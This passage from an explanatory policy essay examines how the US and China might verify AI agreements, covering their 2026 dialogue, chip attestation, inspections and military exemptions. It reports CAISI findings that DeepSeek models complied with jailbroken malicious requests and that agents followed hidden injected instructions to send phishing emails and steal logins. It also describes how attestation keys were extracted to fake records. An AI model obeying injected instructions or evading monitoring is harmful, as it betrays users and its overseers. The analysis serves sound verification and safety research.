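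China's government can demand more from developers, and it already makes them file many public AI services with a regulator. But the US government doesn't know what the regulator learns, or whether China's government would pass it on honestly.

We can extend the earlier arithmetic to cover both problems. Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that an American developer keeps a safety practice. The US government examines the developer, using a method that passes 95% of developers that keep the practice and 30% of those that don't. If China fully trusted the US government, a pass would raise its belief to 83%. But suppose China sees a 50% chance that the government would announce a pass whatever it found. China should then expect it to announce a pass for 97.5% of developers that keep the practice and 65% of those that don't, so a pass would raise China's belief only to 69%.

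Better inspections by the US government would not help much. If its method passed only 5% of neglectful developers, a pass would raise China's belief that the developer was not neglectful to 74%, compared with 97% if China trusted the report.

### The agreement of September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. When they met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command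 and control of nuclear weapons.

The second Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In May the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. They announced the details in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington.

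ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical accounts from both governments. They describe a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in or by November. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue.

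Neither account mentions verification. The two governments announced no inspections or duty to share test results. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House also did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the alert channel as still under development. Exchanging test methods would help each government judge the other's standards but would not show whether any company met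 them.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in involved unauthorised access but did little economic damage, so whether the governments would tell each other about a similar incident could depend on which threshold they chose.

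When a government warns a rival about a problem with its own country's AI system, the rival can usually believe the warning because the admission is embarrassing. Silence is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing has happened, that a company has not told its government about a problem, or that the government has decided not to tell the rival.

### What American evaluators found in DeepSeek's models

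A government can test a rival country's model without permission if the developer has published the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, downloaded three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and ran them on its own servers. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) compares them with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

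The largest differences between the models, all of which are now old, were in security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI tested agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or stole login details in the simulation. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

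CAISI is not a neutral attester. Its parent department promotes American AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Earlier that year, China's foreign ministry had accused governments that restricted DeepSeek of politicising technology. That complaint is a reason to check the 94% figure, but it does not show that the figure is wrong.

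Others can check CAISI's finding by downloading the same model and repeating the attack, and replication is better evidence than CAISI's word. Researchers at the American company Cisco had run a similar test on DeepSeek's original R1 in January 2025, and it complied with all 50 harmful prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% of them and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26%. Cisco's test therefore supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not the idea that American models are generally hard to jailbreak. A laboratory in a country with less at stake could strengthen the evidence by repeating the test.

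Two weeks before CAISI's report, DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* that R1's built-in safety was moderate, about the same as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They said the filters around DeepSeek's own service raised the model's safety considerably. CAISI tested the weights without those filters, so its results apply best to people who download the model and run it themselves.

Replication works less well for some of CAISI's other findings. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests that CAISI keeps private, and a Chinese evaluator would probably draw up a very different list of misleading political narratives.

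CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models. It found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but trailed the leading American models. It also found the model heavily censored in Chinese. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek had put the gap at three to six months. CAISI kept some of its tests unpublished so that developers cannot train their models to pass them, but this also makes the disagreement harder to settle.

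Chinese evaluators have fewer opportunities to test American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or publish the weights of their best models. CAISI's evaluations cover only how released models behave, as did the tests that the two companies ran on each other in 2025.

### Records that a chip signs

An AI chip could provide evidence about what happens inside a data centre. The method, which engineers call remote attestation, has five steps:

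1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip loads a program, it calculates a fingerprint of it, a hash like the one described earlier for model weights. The fingerprint can also cover the weights.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together with its secret key.
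5. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program the developer promised to run.

The random number prevents the developer from sending an old record. If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence that the specified code ran on that chip. Nvidia has offered a version of this since its H100 chip, mainly so that cloud customers can check the machines that handle their data. Nvidia did not design it to give a rival government a full account of a training run.

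The evidence depends on the signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from its processor. They could then make it appear that an AI workload was running on protected Nvidia hardware when it was not. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the owner of a data centre has, and in an arms control agreement the owner is the party with a reason to cheat. Inspectors would therefore also need seals and cameras.

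Each government would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in a chip it sold in China. The US government would be at least as suspicious of a signature from a Huawei chip. Inspectors and hosts had the same problem with information barriers for nuclear warheads, because each side feared that the other had rigged the device.

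Even a genuine signature says nothing about chips that the verifier doesn't know about, or about whether the code is safe.

### Declared data centres, inspectors and neutral countries

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and limit how much computing power anyone could use for training. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored data centre.

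The second limit is so low because a large group of hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ operations quickly. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 20,000 of them would reach that total in a day and a half. Sixteen would take about five years, so a group that small poses little threat to the agreement.

If a country had a million AI chips, 20,000 would be 2% of them. The undeclared sites in Iraq and Syria show how easily a government can leave sites off its declaration. Inspectors would have some advantages. Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare a country's declarations with the factories' sales records. A data centre with 20,000 H100s would also need roughly 30 megawatts of power. However, chips sold before the agreement may be hard to trace, and power use doesn't show what a data centre is doing.

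*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, describing six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that a government would have to defeat several of them to cheat. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes for whistleblowers. The two countries could build the monitoring devices together, without having to trust Nvidia or Huawei. But Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not undergone rigorous testing.

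The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres, as Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. American and Chinese inspectors would be motivated to find violations, but they might also bring home useful information about chips and training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

Inspectors from a third country could reduce this risk by telling each government only whether the other had complied. Algeria played a similar role in the hostage agreement, but it only had to confirm a single departure that everyone would soon see. A neutral inspector in an AI data centre would need technical skills that few countries other than the United States and China have, and most candidates rely heavily on one or both for trade or security. The inspector would also become an attractive target for spies.

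The think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity to verify AI agreements. This might eventually produce some qualified candidates for third-party attestation. IFP also recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, wanted the September talks to cover loss of control and the pace of development, but said no one should expect them to produce a treaty.

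Preparing for verification can take years. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments tested the instruments before they ratified the treaties that depended on them. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test monitoring devices at one ordinary data centre in each country. Neither government would have to limit its AI development first.

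### Amodei's four levels of agreement

The third step of Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says they should attempt this while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He describes four possible agreements, which the Los Angeles Times lists from most to least feasible.

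| Agreement | What an attester would need to see | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | How models respond to dangerous requests, and what governments use them for | Secret government laboratories |
| Test models for cyber and biological risks before release | The unreleased models, and proof that each released model is the one tested | Models that a company or government only uses internally |
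| Set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself | Internal research, computing records and test results over time | Progress at undisclosed sites, or causes it cannot separate |
| Limit the overall pace of development, or pause it | Every large group of AI chips and what it is doing | Undeclared data centres |

Amodei ranked these agreements by how willing governments would be to sign them, but some of the early ones would be difficult for an attester to check. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Adding AI to the ban would not make a secret laboratory any easier to find. An attester could much more easily test publicly available models, by asking them for help with a weapon and reporting how they responded.

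Testing before release leaves clearer evidence. A global standards body could test each model itself and compare the fingerprint of the tested version with that of the released one. But it would need access to unreleased models, and Chinese and American developers might fear that the results would reach their competitors in the other country.

The speed limit would probably be the hardest to attest. Even with unusually deep access to Anthropic, METR could only narrow its estimate of the company's speedup to between 1.5 and 2.8 times. If an agreement had set a limit of two times, METR could not have said whether Anthropic had broken it. A Chinese official would have even less reason than other readers to accept METR's judgement without seeing the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

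Amodei thinks a limit on the overall pace of development is unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. But if governments agreed to one and defined it by computing power, an attester could at least count chips and measure their electricity use. Amodei compares limits on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison suits a limit on chips better than a limit on self-improvement, because inspectors could count chips as they counted missiles.

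Amodei also wants democratic countries to stay as far ahead as possible so that they have time to slow down safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises the White House for setting up the incident channel but wants to keep export controls on China. The two aims are in tension because Chinese officials already suspected in 2024 that American talk of limits was a way to hold their country back. A verifiable agreement that bound both countries equally might ease that suspicion, but American officials would have to accept limits on their country's lead.

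### Military systems

The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons shows how little anyone can attest about military AI. To confirm that China had kept AI out of its nuclear command, an American inspector would have to examine the software and procedures China would use in a nuclear war. No government would allow that. Each country therefore has only the other's statement of its policy, much as Kleinwort Benson had only the Malaysian company's statement of its policy.

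With a military system, the government attests to its own safety practices. It doesn't have to find out what a private company is doing, but it has a very strong reason to lie. Independent evaluators cannot enter without its permission, and an employee who reports a violation may go to prison.

Negotiators could exempt military data centres, much as Argentina and Brazil's agreement makes special arrangements for submarine fuel. But inspectors can weigh uranium before it goes into a submarine and after it comes out. They have no such check on model weights, and an army could copy a civilian model into a secret data centre and train it further.

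Inspectors could instead limit the size of exempt sites by counting the chips that go in, without seeing what they do. Whether this works depends on how strict the overall limit is. A military site with 1,000 H100s would take about a month to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, so even a small exemption would defeat that limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the same site would need about eight years. A looser limit would leave room for some military secrecy, but it would also allow civilian developers to train models far larger than GPT-4.
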